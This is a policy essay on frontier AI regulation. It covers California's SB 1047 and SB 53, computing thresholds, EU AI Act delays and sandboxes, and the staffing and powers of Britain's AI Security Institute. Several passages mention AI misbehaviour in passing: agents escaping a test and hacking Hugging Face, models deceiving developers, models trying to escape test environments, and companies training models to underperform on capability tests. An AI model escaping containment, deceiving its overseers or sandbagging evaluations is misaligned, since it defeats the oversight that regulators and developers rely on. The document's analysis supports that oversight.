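After a government has heard from experts, members of parliament and the public, putting its decision into law often takes a year or more. By then, companies may have replaced the models that prompted the law. Legislators therefore need to decide which parts of the law should stay fixed, which can change, and who may change them. California faced these choices twice in two years, with an expert report in between.

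### From SB 1047 to SB 53

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, Senator Scott Wiener's bill on frontier models. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* reports that it covered models that cost at least $100 million and took 10²⁶ operations (basic computer calculations) to train. Developers would have had to submit safety plans to the state's attorney general and be able to shut their models down, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The attorney general could have held them liable for harm. Many in Silicon Valley, including OpenAI, opposed the bill (Gluck, 2024, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*).

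Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In the veto message, Newsom (2024) argued that a law covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. The bill also applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, regardless of whether anyone was using the model for critical decisions. Newsom agreed that the state couldn't wait for a catastrophe, but wanted rules that were based on evidence and could keep pace with the technology.

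California's governor asked three academic and policy leaders to run a working group. It published a draft in March 2025, received more than 60 comments and finished in June. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) took no position on any bill. It proposed principles under the motto "trust but verify", meaning that developers should disclose what they know and outsiders should be able to check it.

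Wiener had already introduced SB 53, a narrower bill on whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. In July 2025 he added disclosure duties for developers of large models, and MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggests that the experts' report may have encouraged him to do so. The state senate gave its final approval by 29 votes to 8 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025). Newsom signed the bill exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047.

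The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) says SB 53 adopts key elements of the report. The full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) shows which ones.

| What the experts proposed | What SB 53 does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose safety and security practices | Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it | Entered |
| Disclose tests done before release | Large developers must summarise risk assessments for each new model | Entered |
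| Compulsory incident reports from developers, voluntary ones from users | Developers have 15 days, and anyone may report | Entered |
| Protect whistleblowers, even if a danger breaks no law | Covers such dangers, but only for staff who handle serious safety risks | Weakened |
| Have independent evaluators check models | Developers must describe their approach to outside evaluation, but need not use it | Weakened |
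| Share incident reports with expert agencies | The state may share them | Weakened |
| Don't rely on computing power alone | Computing power defines a frontier model, and revenue decides who has the main duties | Weakened |
| Make thresholds easy to update | A state department makes yearly recommendations | Weakened |
| Protect outside researchers from legal threats | Nothing | Dropped |
| Disclose more about how developers get training data | Nothing | Dropped |
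| Disclose how people use the models | Nothing | Dropped |

Legislators accepted most of the experts' recommendations that relied on trust, but few of those that required verification. The experts had named three key instruments for transparency: whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information. SB 53 repeats their sentence almost word for word but omits third-party evaluations.

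The law still lets the attorney general seek up to $1 million from a large developer for each violation, including a failure to follow the developer's own framework. Large developers must also send the state summaries, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Officials therefore learn something about unreleased models, which the EU's AI Act largely doesn't cover.

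SB 53 defines the incidents that must be reported narrowly. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer counts only if this materially increases the risk of catastrophe. The OpenAI agents that escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 might well have fallen outside both definitions. Bommasani and colleagues had recommended starting with a narrow definition, so that important reports wouldn't get lost among trivial ones, but they also suggested letting the agency widen it later, which SB 53 doesn't allow.

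It is hard to say how much the experts influenced the new law. SB 1047 already included safety plans, so their report may have mattered most by giving Newsom a reason to sign a milder bill. The new law has no equivalent of SB 1047's shutdown requirement or oversight board. It keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, although Newsom had criticised SB 1047 for singling out large models.

### What should trigger a duty

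A threshold determines who has to obey a rule. Bommasani and colleagues compare thresholds by when a company can know it is covered, how easily anyone can measure the quantity, and whether outsiders can check it.

| Trigger | When the company knows | Can outsiders check? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Before training | Yes, with data-centre records | Poor guide to danger |
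| Measured capability | After testing | Yes, by repeating the tests | Tests can miss abilities |
| Revenue | After the year's accounts | Usually | Misses small companies with strong models |
| Use | After release | Partly, but rarely if the weights are public | Too late for duties before release |

The best trigger depends on the purpose of the rule. Revenue makes sense if legislators want to spare start-ups the paperwork. Capability makes more sense for a rule meant to stop models from helping criminals make weapons, because a small company's model can be just as dangerous as a large company's. Bommasani and colleagues advised against general measures of company size, pointing to DeepSeek, a small Chinese company whose models became very influential. SB 53 nevertheless reserves its main duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers must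 still report incidents, but the law's fines apply only to large developers.

Outsiders need to be able to check whether a law's trigger covers a company, because the company may otherwise decide that the law doesn't apply to it. New York City requires employers to publish bias audits of some automated hiring tools, but leaves each employer to judge whether its tool is covered. In 2024 Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found only 18 published audits, and they couldn't tell how many of the employers without one were breaking the law.

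### How a computing threshold ages

Computing power is the most common trigger because a company can calculate it before training starts. But developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. Suppose that in 2026 it takes 10²⁶ operations to train a model that can help make a biological weapon, and that efficiency doubles every year. After t years, the same ability takes

10²⁶ ÷ 2ᵗ operations

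Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that the amount of computing used by the largest models grows about fourfold each year. If those models start at a fixed threshold of 10²⁶ operations, they will soon be far above it.

| Year | Needed for the dangerous ability | Used by the largest models |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 2027 | 5 × 10²⁵ | 4 × 10²⁶ |
| 2029 | 1.25 × 10²⁵ | 6.4 × 10²⁷ |
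| 2031 | 3.1 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁹ |

From 2027, a company can build the dangerous model without reaching a threshold fixed at 10²⁶ operations. By 2029, the threshold also covers models trained with 1/64 of the computing power used for the largest ones, and the developers of these smaller models may be far behind the frontier.

Legislators can't fix both problems by changing the threshold, because they would have to halve it every year to keep covering models with the dangerous ability but quadruple it every year to cover only the leading developers. By 2029 the two thresholds would differ by a factor of 512, so legislators need to state in the law which aim the threshold serves.

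Writing a yearly reduction into the law would help only if legislators guessed the rate correctly. If they halve the threshold each year but efficiency triples each year, the threshold will be more than three times too high after three years. Developers can also train a small model on the answers of a larger one, or improve a model's results by giving it more computing power when it answers a question. Neither method adds much to the computing power counted for the model's training.

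Bommasani and colleagues conclude that computing power works best as a simple first filter. A regulator could ask every developer above a low threshold for test results, then impose the expensive duties only on models with dangerous abilities. The EU's AI Act is similar in that it presumes a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, but the Commission can also designate smaller models based on other criteria, such as test results or the number of business users.

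### Who may change the rules

California's Department of Technology must review SB 53's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can change them. In the EU, the Commission can change the computing threshold itself, unless the European Parliament or the member governments object within three months. The EU can therefore react faster, but its elected representatives have less control.

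Britain often uses secondary legislation, which lets ministers fill in the details of an act. Parliament can normally accept or reject such rules but not amend them, and the House of Commons last rejected one in 1979. A minister with wide powers to make these rules could loosen an AI law with little debate.

Legislators can sensibly keep in the statute whatever voters would expect them to decide: who has duties, what rights people have, how large fines can be and when officials may stop a release. The regulator can then set the number of test runs, the form of an incident report and the exact threshold. Parliament can also limit the regulator's discretion, for example by letting it move a computing threshold between 10²⁵ and 10²⁷ operations but requiring a parliamentary vote to set one outside that range.

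SB 53 lets each large developer set its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities and change them, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. A developer can probably update its tests faster than any agency could. But it can also loosen its framework when a rival gets ahead, or write one so vague that nobody could prove a violation. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but they have to justify the redactions and keep the unredacted text for five years.

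Giving an agency the job of updating rules doesn't guarantee speed. Dickinson says American rulemaking has so many procedural steps that agencies often avoid it and rely on guidance and informal enforcement, which are harder for the public to see and challenge. He calls this ossification. He would rely instead on existing laws, such as those on fraud and negligence, which have no computing threshold to go out of date. But courts mostly act after someone has suffered harm, and negligence law doesn't give officials test results before a model's release.

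### Review dates, expiry dates and danger signs

A review clause requires somebody to re-examine a law by a certain date, but the law stays in force if nobody acts. An expiry clause, often called a sunset clause, ends the law unless legislators renew it. The choice should depend on whether it would be worse to keep a bad law or lose a good one. An expiry clause suits an expensive rule of doubtful value, since a useless rule is otherwise hard to repeal. A review clause is safer for incident reporting, which costs little and would be needed in a crisis.

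Laws can also expire by accident. Despite broad support, an American law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats lapsed on 30 September 2025 during a budget dispute. Congress revived it six weeks later. Legislators can reduce this risk by setting the expiry date well away from budget deadlines and elections, and by allowing one short extension.

Reviews can make a law stricter. The AI Act requires regular review of its list of banned practices. In 2026 the EU added to the list AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites the spread of such systems since the original law as a reason in its recitals. The new bans have applied since 2 December.

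Legislators can also pass a rule now that takes effect only if a warning sign appears. They need to specify the sign, who measures it and how often, how soon the duty begins once the sign appears, and what would end the duty. SB 53 already contains a simple conditional rule, under which its plan for a public computing cluster takes effect only if the legislature funds it.

If a test for dangerous capabilities triggers a rule, the test has to be reliable. Suppose developers must restrict access to any model that succeeds in at least 30% of attempts at a certain cyberattack. A model with a true success rate of 20% has about a one in three chance of reaching 30% in a test of ten attempts. With 100 attempts, the chance falls to about 1%. A company might also train its model to do badly on the test to avoid the restriction, so an independent body should run the test and keep some of the tasks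 secret.

Some companies restrict a model before the evidence of danger is conclusive. Bommasani and colleagues note that Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them. A law could likewise require safeguards once a developer can no longer show that its model lacks a dangerous ability. That would protect the public better than waiting for proof, but it would also restrict some harmless models.

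### The EU's code of practice

The AI Act sets broad duties for developers of general-purpose models and leaves the details to a code of practice. Drafting began in September 2024 with an online meeting of nearly 1,000 participants. Thirteen independent experts wrote the text, with input from AI companies, academics, campaigners and copyright holders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). They published three drafts for comment before the final version.

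Technology's Legal Edge (2025) notes that the code was due in May 2025. It came out on 10 July, 23 days before the duties began to apply. Consulting so many people probably improved the code, but it left companies little time to prepare. The EU reduced the problem by waiting another year before enforcing the duties.

Companies don't have to sign the code. Those that do can show they comply with the Act by following the code, while others have to prove compliance in their own way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A voluntary code can go into more detail than legislators could, and the EU can revise it without reopening the Act. But companies had a strong influence on a text that no elected official had to vote on, and they could still refuse to sign it afterwards.

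The code also gives companies less legal protection than an official European standard would, because a company that follows such a standard is presumed to comply with the law. As of October 2026, the Commission had not yet requested standards for general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service has since updated.

### The 16-month postponement

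Missing standards caused more trouble for high-risk systems, such as software that filters job applicants. Their developers were supposed to meet the Act's requirements from 2 August 2026. In 2023 the Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies to write standards explaining how. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. Many member states were also late in setting up the authorities to supervise the companies.

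The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU technology law. High-risk systems sold on their own now have until 2 December 2027, 16 months longer than before. Those built into products such as machinery have until August 2028, a year longer. Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* notes that the new dates became official on 24 July 2026, nine days before the old deadline.

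A company that prepared on time therefore spent more than one that waited. If compliance staff and auditors cost €25,000 a month, being ready 16 months early cost €400,000. Other companies will have noticed, and may put off preparing in the hope of another postponement in 2027.

Postponing the duties was still better than enforcing requirements that companies had no agreed way to meet. But reopening the law let legislators change more than the dates. They narrowed the definition of a safety component, which helps decide whether a system counts as high-risk, and softened the duty to train staff in using AI. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks they changed too little, because the Act still demands too much of high-risk systems and the EU has only delayed those demands. Supporters of strict rules could reply that people have gone without the promised protection for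 another 16 months.

The EU could have avoided a last-minute change by starting the duties a year after the standards came out, but this would have given companies, which help write the standards, a reason to work slowly. The Commission's proposal addressed this by starting the duties once the necessary standards and guidance were ready, but no later than a fixed date. Legislators chose fixed dates alone, which are easier to plan for but could leave companies with the same problem if the remaining standards are late again.

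### Regulatory sandboxes and their staff

A regulatory sandbox is a supervised trial of a new product, often under relaxed rules. Mark Walport, then Britain's chief scientific adviser, proposed the idea, modelling it on clinical trials of medicines. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (Ahern, 2025) traces the first one to Britain's financial regulator in 2016.

A company applies with a product and a plan. It and the regulator agree on how long the trial will last, how many customers may take part, what the company must measure and when it must stop. For example, a hospital might try an AI system for sorting emergency patients on one ward for six months, with a nurse checking every decision. At the end, the company knows whether it can legally sell the product, and the regulator knows whether the rules make sense.

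The AI Act requires every EU country to have a sandbox for AI. The Digital Omnibus moved the deadline from August 2026 to August 2027. Unlike many financial sandboxes, these don't relax the legal requirements, though a company that follows the agreed plan in good faith won't face fines under the Act. Ahern doubts that companies will find this attractive, because they have to show confidential information to the authority that may later punish them, and their product isn't presumed to comply when they leave. If countries interpret the Act differently, companies may choose the most lenient sandbox.

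Sandboxes need a lot of staff for the number of companies they help. Britain's financial regulator gave each company its own case officer, and in its first two rounds it accepted 50 of 146 applications. An AI trial may need more people, since someone has to understand the model, the law and the hospital or bank that uses the model. If each trial takes two specialists six months, a team of 12 can run 12 trials a year. If 60 companies apply that year, the regulator must turn away 48 or find another 48 specialists. Ahern notes that the AI Act requires authorities to keep up with demand. Small countries can save staff by sharing a sandbox.

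There is little evidence on whether sandboxes are worth this effort. Ahern cites studies linking financial sandboxes to more investment in the sector, but findings on competition are mixed. An advice service can often help many more companies for the same money. Sandboxes make the most sense for products that raise new legal questions and can be tested on a small group of people. They don't suit a frontier model that could leak or escape, because the regulator could not limit the harm to the people taking part.

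### Limiting the costs of flexibility

Every review gives companies and campaigners another chance to change the law, and companies can usually afford more lobbyists. Suppose an industry has a 20% chance of weakening a rule at each review. After five yearly reviews, the chance that the rule has survived intact is

0.8⁵ = 33%

A computing threshold may be useless after five years, so a law should set different review timetables for different parts. A regulator could update thresholds and test methods every year, while the basic duties and fines stayed the same for five years unless parliament chose to reopen them.

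The yearly reviews should be limited to questions listed in the law, such as whether the threshold still covers the intended models. The regulator should publish the evidence it received, records of its meetings with companies, and the reasons for its decisions. Companies would then know months ahead what might change, and a parliamentary committee could question the regulator before the change took effect. This would add a few months to each update, so the regulator also needs an emergency power to tighten a rule at once. Emergency changes should lapse after perhaps 90 days unless parliament confirms them.

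## Building a public body able to do the work

A regulator needs skilled people before it can update thresholds every year, repeat companies' tests or tighten a rule overnight. Legislators can write these duties into a bill quickly, but hiring the people may take years. Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* that a regulator can order a company to be transparent and still be unable to tell whether the company has complied.

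State capacity is the staff, money, knowledge and legal powers a state uses to carry out its decisions. Any government can claim to have it, so outsiders should ask about each of these parts.

| Part | What an outsider can ask |
|---|---|
| Technical staff | How many people here could test a new frontier model tomorrow? |
| Pay and hiring | How many weeks pass between an application and a first day at work? |
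| Computing power | How long can a test run before the money runs out? |
| Secure facilities | Could a model under test reach the open internet? |
| Budget | For how many years is it guaranteed, and by whom? |
| Legal powers | What happens if a company says no? |
| Independence | Who can dismiss the head or stop a report? |
| Links with other regulators | Who receives a worrying result, and do they have to reply? |

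A public body's weakness in one area can cancel its strength in another. In September 2026, AISI had plenty of skilled testers, but it couldn't test the models that companies held back.

### How Britain built AISI

In April 2023 the British government announced a £100 million task force on frontier AI, modelled on the Vaccine Taskforce of 2020. Each had a chair from outside government, direct access to the Prime Minister and money it could commit quickly. The AI task force's chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, wrote that September that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had employed only one full-time frontier AI researcher when he arrived. The task force became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

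The Vaccine Taskforce was a good model for starting AISI but a poor one for running it afterwards. The taskforce bought vaccines that a separate regulator then judged, and the government closed it in 2022. AISI has to judge AI products itself, and companies keep releasing new ones, so it can't depend for long on people who join for an emergency and then go back to their careers.

Hiring was the first obstacle. British law normally requires open competition for civil service jobs, which takes months, while new hires at AI companies often start within a week of applying. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes an exception for AISI. From 2024 the commission, which oversees fair hiring, let AISI fill certain types of technical post without a full competition. Candidates still had several technical and behavioural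 interviews, and the commission monitored the appointments and published the senior ones. It has since offered the same arrangement to other public bodies.

However, many of these jobs are temporary. As Gould told Parliament in *Civil Servants* (2025), ministers can bring in specialists without competition for up to two years. The Civil Service Commission's *Class Bulk Appointees April September 2025* (2025) shows that AISI's head of testing received a 24-month appointment in April 2025. Two years is enough to learn the job and build a set of tests, but the institute may then have to start again with someone else.

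Pay limits hiring too. AISI's job advertisements in 2024 and 2025 offered technical staff between about £65,000 and £145,000, and roughly half of the top figure was a special allowance for technical skills. Anthropic has advertised research jobs in London at more than £200,000, plus shares. The institute has little room to go higher, because the top salary for the official in charge of all AI policy in the science department is £174,000, according to Civil Service World's *DSIT offers £174k for AI and emerging tech DG*.

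Even so, the AI Security Institute has recruited well. By March 2026 it had more than 100 technical staff and had tested over 30 advanced models, according to DSIT (2026), the science department's annual report. The institute lists leaders who came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and GCHQ, Britain's electronic intelligence agency. People will evidently accept lower pay to do this work and to get early access to models that few others see.

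Keeping senior people has been harder. AISI's director left for another government post in 2025, an interim director took over, and by November 2026 de Zoete and Burnikell were in charge. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, stepped back from full-time work in September 2026 for personal reasons, according to Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Leung was also the Prime Minister's adviser on AI, so both posts became vacant. Holding both roles had also made the separation between testing and policy less clear.

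AISI's budget has grown steadily. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports that the government gave it £240 million in 2025, and the institute's website has listed its funding as £66 million a year. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million in October. Spread over three years, that would raise the yearly budget by about 60%. But the same package also paid for a biosecurity laboratory, a centre for finding weaknesses in software and a cyber-defence programme, all of which will need similar staff.

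### Computing power, containment and legal powers

In July 2026 AISI warned in a briefing that cheap tests can make a model look safer than it is, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) summarises the briefing. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of completing a cyberattack on each attempt, and each attempt costs £50. A tester who spends £500 on ten attempts has an 18% chance of seeing it succeed. Spending £10,000 on 200 attempts, as a criminal gang would willingly do to get into a bank, raises the chance of success to 98%.

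Britain has a public supercomputer for AI research, Isambard-AI in Bristol, but the strongest models run on their owners' computers. A public body must either pay the companies to use these models or accept free access. The new biosecurity laboratory will get £100 million from taxpayers and up to £200 million worth of free access to models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The offer is generous, but the two companies could stop much of the laboratory's work by withdrawing it.

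Testers need secure facilities because a model that is good at hacking may try to escape the test environment. In September 2026, Narayan (2026) told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* about agents that had done consequential things their operators never intended. AISI, OpenAI and Anthropic were among the organisations that had reported such incidents. The institute deserves credit for reporting its own failure, but a body that tests other organisations' containment needs to be better at containment than they are.

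AISI still has no statutory powers. When asked in July 2025 whether it would get any, the minister Feryal Clark replied that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use (Clark, 2025, *AI Security Institute*). Under this approach, the medicines regulator deals with a faulty diagnostic tool and the financial regulator with a biased lending model. This works if those regulators receive AISI's findings and have staff who can understand them, but less well for a dangerous ability in a general-purpose model, because no existing regulator's main job covers it.

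AISI has no statute of its own, so ministers can change its task without asking Parliament. When the government renamed the institute in 2025, it said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It also announced work with the defence ministry's laboratory. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* warned that frontier models used in defence carry security risks of their own. A narrower task may well suit a small staff, but ministers can use the same power to steer the institute away from embarrassing subjects.

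Cavanaugh and Camilleri praise the institute but worry that it will take on too much. They advise it not to become a research funder or to lead the government's own use of AI. It took two months to confirm a meeting with MPs, which could be an early sign of strain or just of poor organisation.

### AISI, its counterparts and an older regulator

| | AISI | CAISI | EU AI Office | US Nuclear Regulatory Commission |
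|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Over 100 technical (2026) | Money for perhaps 40 (2024) | Over 125 of all kinds (2025) | About 2,800 (2025) |
| Money | About £66 million a year, before the October increase | Up to $10 million (2024) | €46.5 million to start with (2024) | About $944 million (2025) |
| Who pays | Taxpayers | Taxpayers | Taxpayers | Mostly the industry |
| If a company refuses to cooperate | No penalty | No penalty | Fines | Fines, or loss of its licence |
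| Who can change its task | Ministers | The Commerce Department | EU legislators | Congress |

The CAISI staff figure is based on an assumed cost of $250,000 a year for each specialist, including overheads. Basic pay for most American civil servants was capped at about $195,000 in 2025, well below what a frontier company offers. Britain has testers but lacks the legal powers of the EU's AI Office, which are the strongest of the three AI bodies. The AI Office is still looking for testers, and its staff total includes lawyers, economists and assistants. It has hired many of its technology specialists on temporary contracts, with basic pay starting at about €4,000 a month.

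The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has about 30 employees for each of the country's 94 working power reactors, though some of them oversee hospitals and other users of radioactive material. At least two inspectors work full time at every power plant. Inspectors normally have to leave a plant within seven years so that they don't grow too close to the people they inspect. METR's staff inside Anthropic do something similar, but the company can ask them to leave.

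American law requires the nuclear industry to pay for nearly all of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's budget, at more than $5 million a year per reactor. Congress sets the budget before the commission sets the fees, so a company that objects to an inspection can't cut the inspector's pay. The commission's independence has been less secure than its funding. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed a commissioner, although commissioners serve fixed terms by law.

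The Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines in the United States, shows how charging companies fees can go wrong. Since 1992 drug companies have paid the agency to review their applications, and the 2026 fee for a new drug is about $4.7 million. The agency used the money to hire reviewers, and the median approval time for standard new drugs fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 in 2001. In return it accepted review deadlines, which it renegotiates with the industry every five years. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later.

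A government could charge frontier companies in the same way. If six companies split AISI's £66 million annual budget equally, each would pay £11 million a year, a small sum compared with the cost of training a frontier model. But the institute would lose a sixth of its income if one of them left Britain. Parliament should therefore set the budget, have the Treasury cover any shortfall, and keep the companies out of negotiations over testing deadlines.

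### How many testers a country needs

Suppose a public body has to test 24 frontier models a year, about twice AISI's average rate so far. Each evaluation takes a team of eight people six weeks, including a retest after the company fixes any problems. That makes 1,152 person-weeks of work a year. A specialist works about 44 weeks a year after holidays, but should spend half of that building new tests and keeping up with research, which leaves 22 weeks for evaluations.

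Some posts will always be empty or filled by someone still learning. If a quarter of the staff leave each year, and it takes three months to replace each of them and another three to train the replacement, the body loses an eighth of its capacity. The number of specialists it needs is

Staff = (models × weeks × team size) ÷ (testing weeks × (1 − turnover × years lost per departure))

= 1,152 ÷ (22 × 0.875) = 60

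| Share of staff leaving each year | Half a year lost per departure | A full year lost per departure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55 | 58 |
| 25% | 60 | 70 |
| 50% | 70 | 105 |

If everyone left after two years, half the staff would go each year. Combined with slow hiring, that would raise the number needed from 60 to 105. AISI's faster recruitment therefore helps a great deal, but the short appointments that come with it offset part of the benefit.

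Averages also understate the staff needed in busy months. If seven companies released models in the same six weeks, testing them all would take 56 people, more than a body with 60 posts would have trained and available. The American order allows only 30 days, so a team there would need about 12 people instead of eight to do the same work, if it could be split among that many.

These 60 people would only run evaluations. The body would need more staff to handle incident reports, inspections, legal cases and models that companies use internally. However, AI agents may soon do part of the testing, though someone would have to check their work.

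Higher pay would cost less than ministers tend to assume. Paying all 60 testers £300,000 instead of £145,000 would add £9.3 million a year before pensions and taxes, or 14% of AISI's £66 million budget. The main obstacle is political, since newspapers would notice officials who earned far more than the Prime Minister.

### Borrowing people and paying auditors

A government that can't hire enough specialists can borrow them, most quickly through secondments, in which an employer lends someone to the government. DSIT's *Response* to an information request says that the science department takes significant numbers of secondees and fixed-term technical staff. A secondee from an AI company knows how its models work, but expects to return there and may go easy on a future manager. Governments can reduce the risk from such conflicts of interest by keeping secondees away from their own employer's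 models and from its rivals' secrets. Fellows paid by a foundation pose a similar risk.

Contracts with universities give a testing body access to rare knowledge, such as virology, that it needs only occasionally. In 2025 the EU's AI Office offered about €9 million in contracts for outside help assessing dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. But universities work too slowly to keep up with companies' release schedules, and few have rooms where they can handle secret material. A body that contracts out all its testing may also lose the ability to tell good work from bad.

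Private auditors can expand fastest because they can pay market salaries. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI should help set the requirements for these firms in Britain, and that the national accreditation service should certify the firms that meet them. AISI's free testing software, Inspect, would make it cheaper for new firms to start.

Auditors may try to please whoever pays them. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who often falsely reported that pollution was just below the legal limit. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to 233 factories, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had engineers recheck some of the readings. The auditors became 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories polluted less.

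The researchers changed several things at once, so nobody knows which change mattered most, and smoke is easier to measure than a model's intentions. The study is still a good reason for governments to collect audit fees centrally and assign the auditors themselves. They would need enough testers of their own to recheck a sample of the audits.

### Regulatory markets

*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposes that governments license private firms to regulate AI instead of writing detailed rules themselves.

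The government first sets an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. It then licenses private firms to regulate if they show they can achieve that outcome. Every company that makes self-driving cars must hire one of these firms and obey its requirements. The private regulators choose their own methods and compete for clients by making regulation cheaper and less of a nuisance. The government checks the outcomes and withdraws the licence of any regulator whose clients cause too much harm.

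Hadfield and Clark argue that governments lack the money and skill to keep up with AI, while private regulators could attract both. Officials would only have to measure results, which is easier than deciding how engineers should achieve them.

Critics expect companies to choose the most lenient regulator. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage investments, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later failed. Hadfield and Clark answer that a lenient regulator would lose its licence. This is convincing for self-driving cars, because they have enough accidents for officials to compare one regulator's clients with another's.

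The case for judging regulators by their records is much less convincing for catastrophes. Suppose one regulator's clients run a 0.5% yearly risk of a disaster and a laxer regulator's clients run a 2% risk. After five years, the careful regulator has a 97.5% chance of a clean record and the lax one has a 90% chance. The government would probably see two clean records and have no grounds to withdraw either licence, while companies would notice that the lax regulator was cheaper.

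The market would also be small. If three private regulators shared six frontier companies, losing one client would cost a regulator about half its income, so it would be reluctant to fail that client's model. Governments would need their own experts to grant licences, so the plan would reduce the shortage of public expertise but not end it. In 2025, California legislators considered a milder version, SB 813, which would have given companies some protection in court if an approved private body certified them. The bill didn't pass that year.

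Regulatory markets could suit hiring software or medical tools, because many companies make them and officials can count the harms. For frontier models, a government would do better to run the most important tests itself.

### Small states and a state government

A country of two million people can't employ 60 people to test frontier AI models. Engin and colleagues add that many poorer countries depend on infrastructure they don't control and face companies with far more engineers and lawyers than their regulators have. Ten small countries could share a team of 60 by paying for six people each. Caribbean countries already do something like this with medicines. Their joint office reviews products that larger regulators have approved and recommends them to its members.

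AISI can provide some of what a small state lacks. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, ten other countries have set up similar institutes, often with British help, and several use Inspect. Institutes from different countries have also run joint tests, one of which covered ten languages, including Kiswahili, Malay and Telugu. A small state can contribute most to multilingual tests like this, because an American company may never check whether its safeguards work in a language with few speakers.

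A small state can't rely entirely on AISI's test results, because AISI may have promised a company not to share the details and can itself lose access to models. The state therefore needs perhaps five people of its own who can read a foreign evaluation critically, test models in local languages, and respond when something goes wrong. It can also refuse to buy a model for its hospitals unless the company shows it the test results.

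Governments in rich countries run short of staff too. For *Between Niti and Nyaya*, Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine members of North Carolina's AI advisory council, five before and four after the state published its AI plan in July 2026. The plan has 25 recommendations, each with an owner and a date. One member said that the people who had to carry it out were overwhelmed, and that the council had set the pace of some commitments to match the available staff because those commitments "would require too much effort and human capacity".

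As a result, the easy duties came first. State agencies must already list the AI systems they use, which an existing office can do as part of its work. They must also notify people whom AI may affect, but the rule gives nobody a right to enforce this. For now, there is only a recommendation to let people complain about AI-assisted decisions and have them corrected, which would need new staff and legal authority. A plan to appoint officials to handle such concerns is set for December 2027, and the state expects to pay for it by reallocating existing funds.

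Nine interviews can't show that staffing was the main cause. Council members may prefer to blame a shortage of people over a lack of political will. Some described pressure from industry and a race with other states. Gaikwad and colleagues accept that all of these could have acted together. It is sensible for a government to match the pace of its commitments to its capacity if it says openly that it is doing this and then hires more staff. Otherwise, people may trust a system because it has a public plan, and discover only after a mistake that they have nowhere to complain.

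### Signs of a hollow regulator

A hollow regulator has duties and a budget but can't do the work. Before the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, killing 11 people, the American agency in charge of offshore drilling had rules that looked demanding on paper but only 55 inspectors for about 3,000 facilities in the Gulf of Mexico. It also collected the government's income from the drilling it was supposed to regulate.

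Outsiders can look for similar signs in an AI regulator, though most of them have innocent explanations too.

| Sign | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|
| Technical posts stay empty for months | The body has just expanded |
| It has never used its strongest power | Companies comply because the power exists |
| Its findings always match the companies' own | The companies test honestly and well |
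| It stops publishing | The results would help attackers |
| Senior staff keep leaving for companies it oversees | Those companies are hiring from everywhere |
| New duties arrive without new money | Software has taken over some of the work |

A committee of parliament could settle many of these doubts by picking one safety result published by a company each year and asking the regulator to reproduce it without the company's help. If the regulator couldn't, the committee would learn whether the regulator had lacked staff, computing power or legal access to the model, and could ask the minister to provide what was missing.

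## Checking whether the advice and the policy worked

A parliamentary committee that reproduces a company's safety result can learn whether its regulator is competent, but not whether the government's AI policy has made anyone safer. Reviewers need to ask separately whether the advice was right given what people knew at the time, whether ministers used it, and whether the policy lowered the risk.

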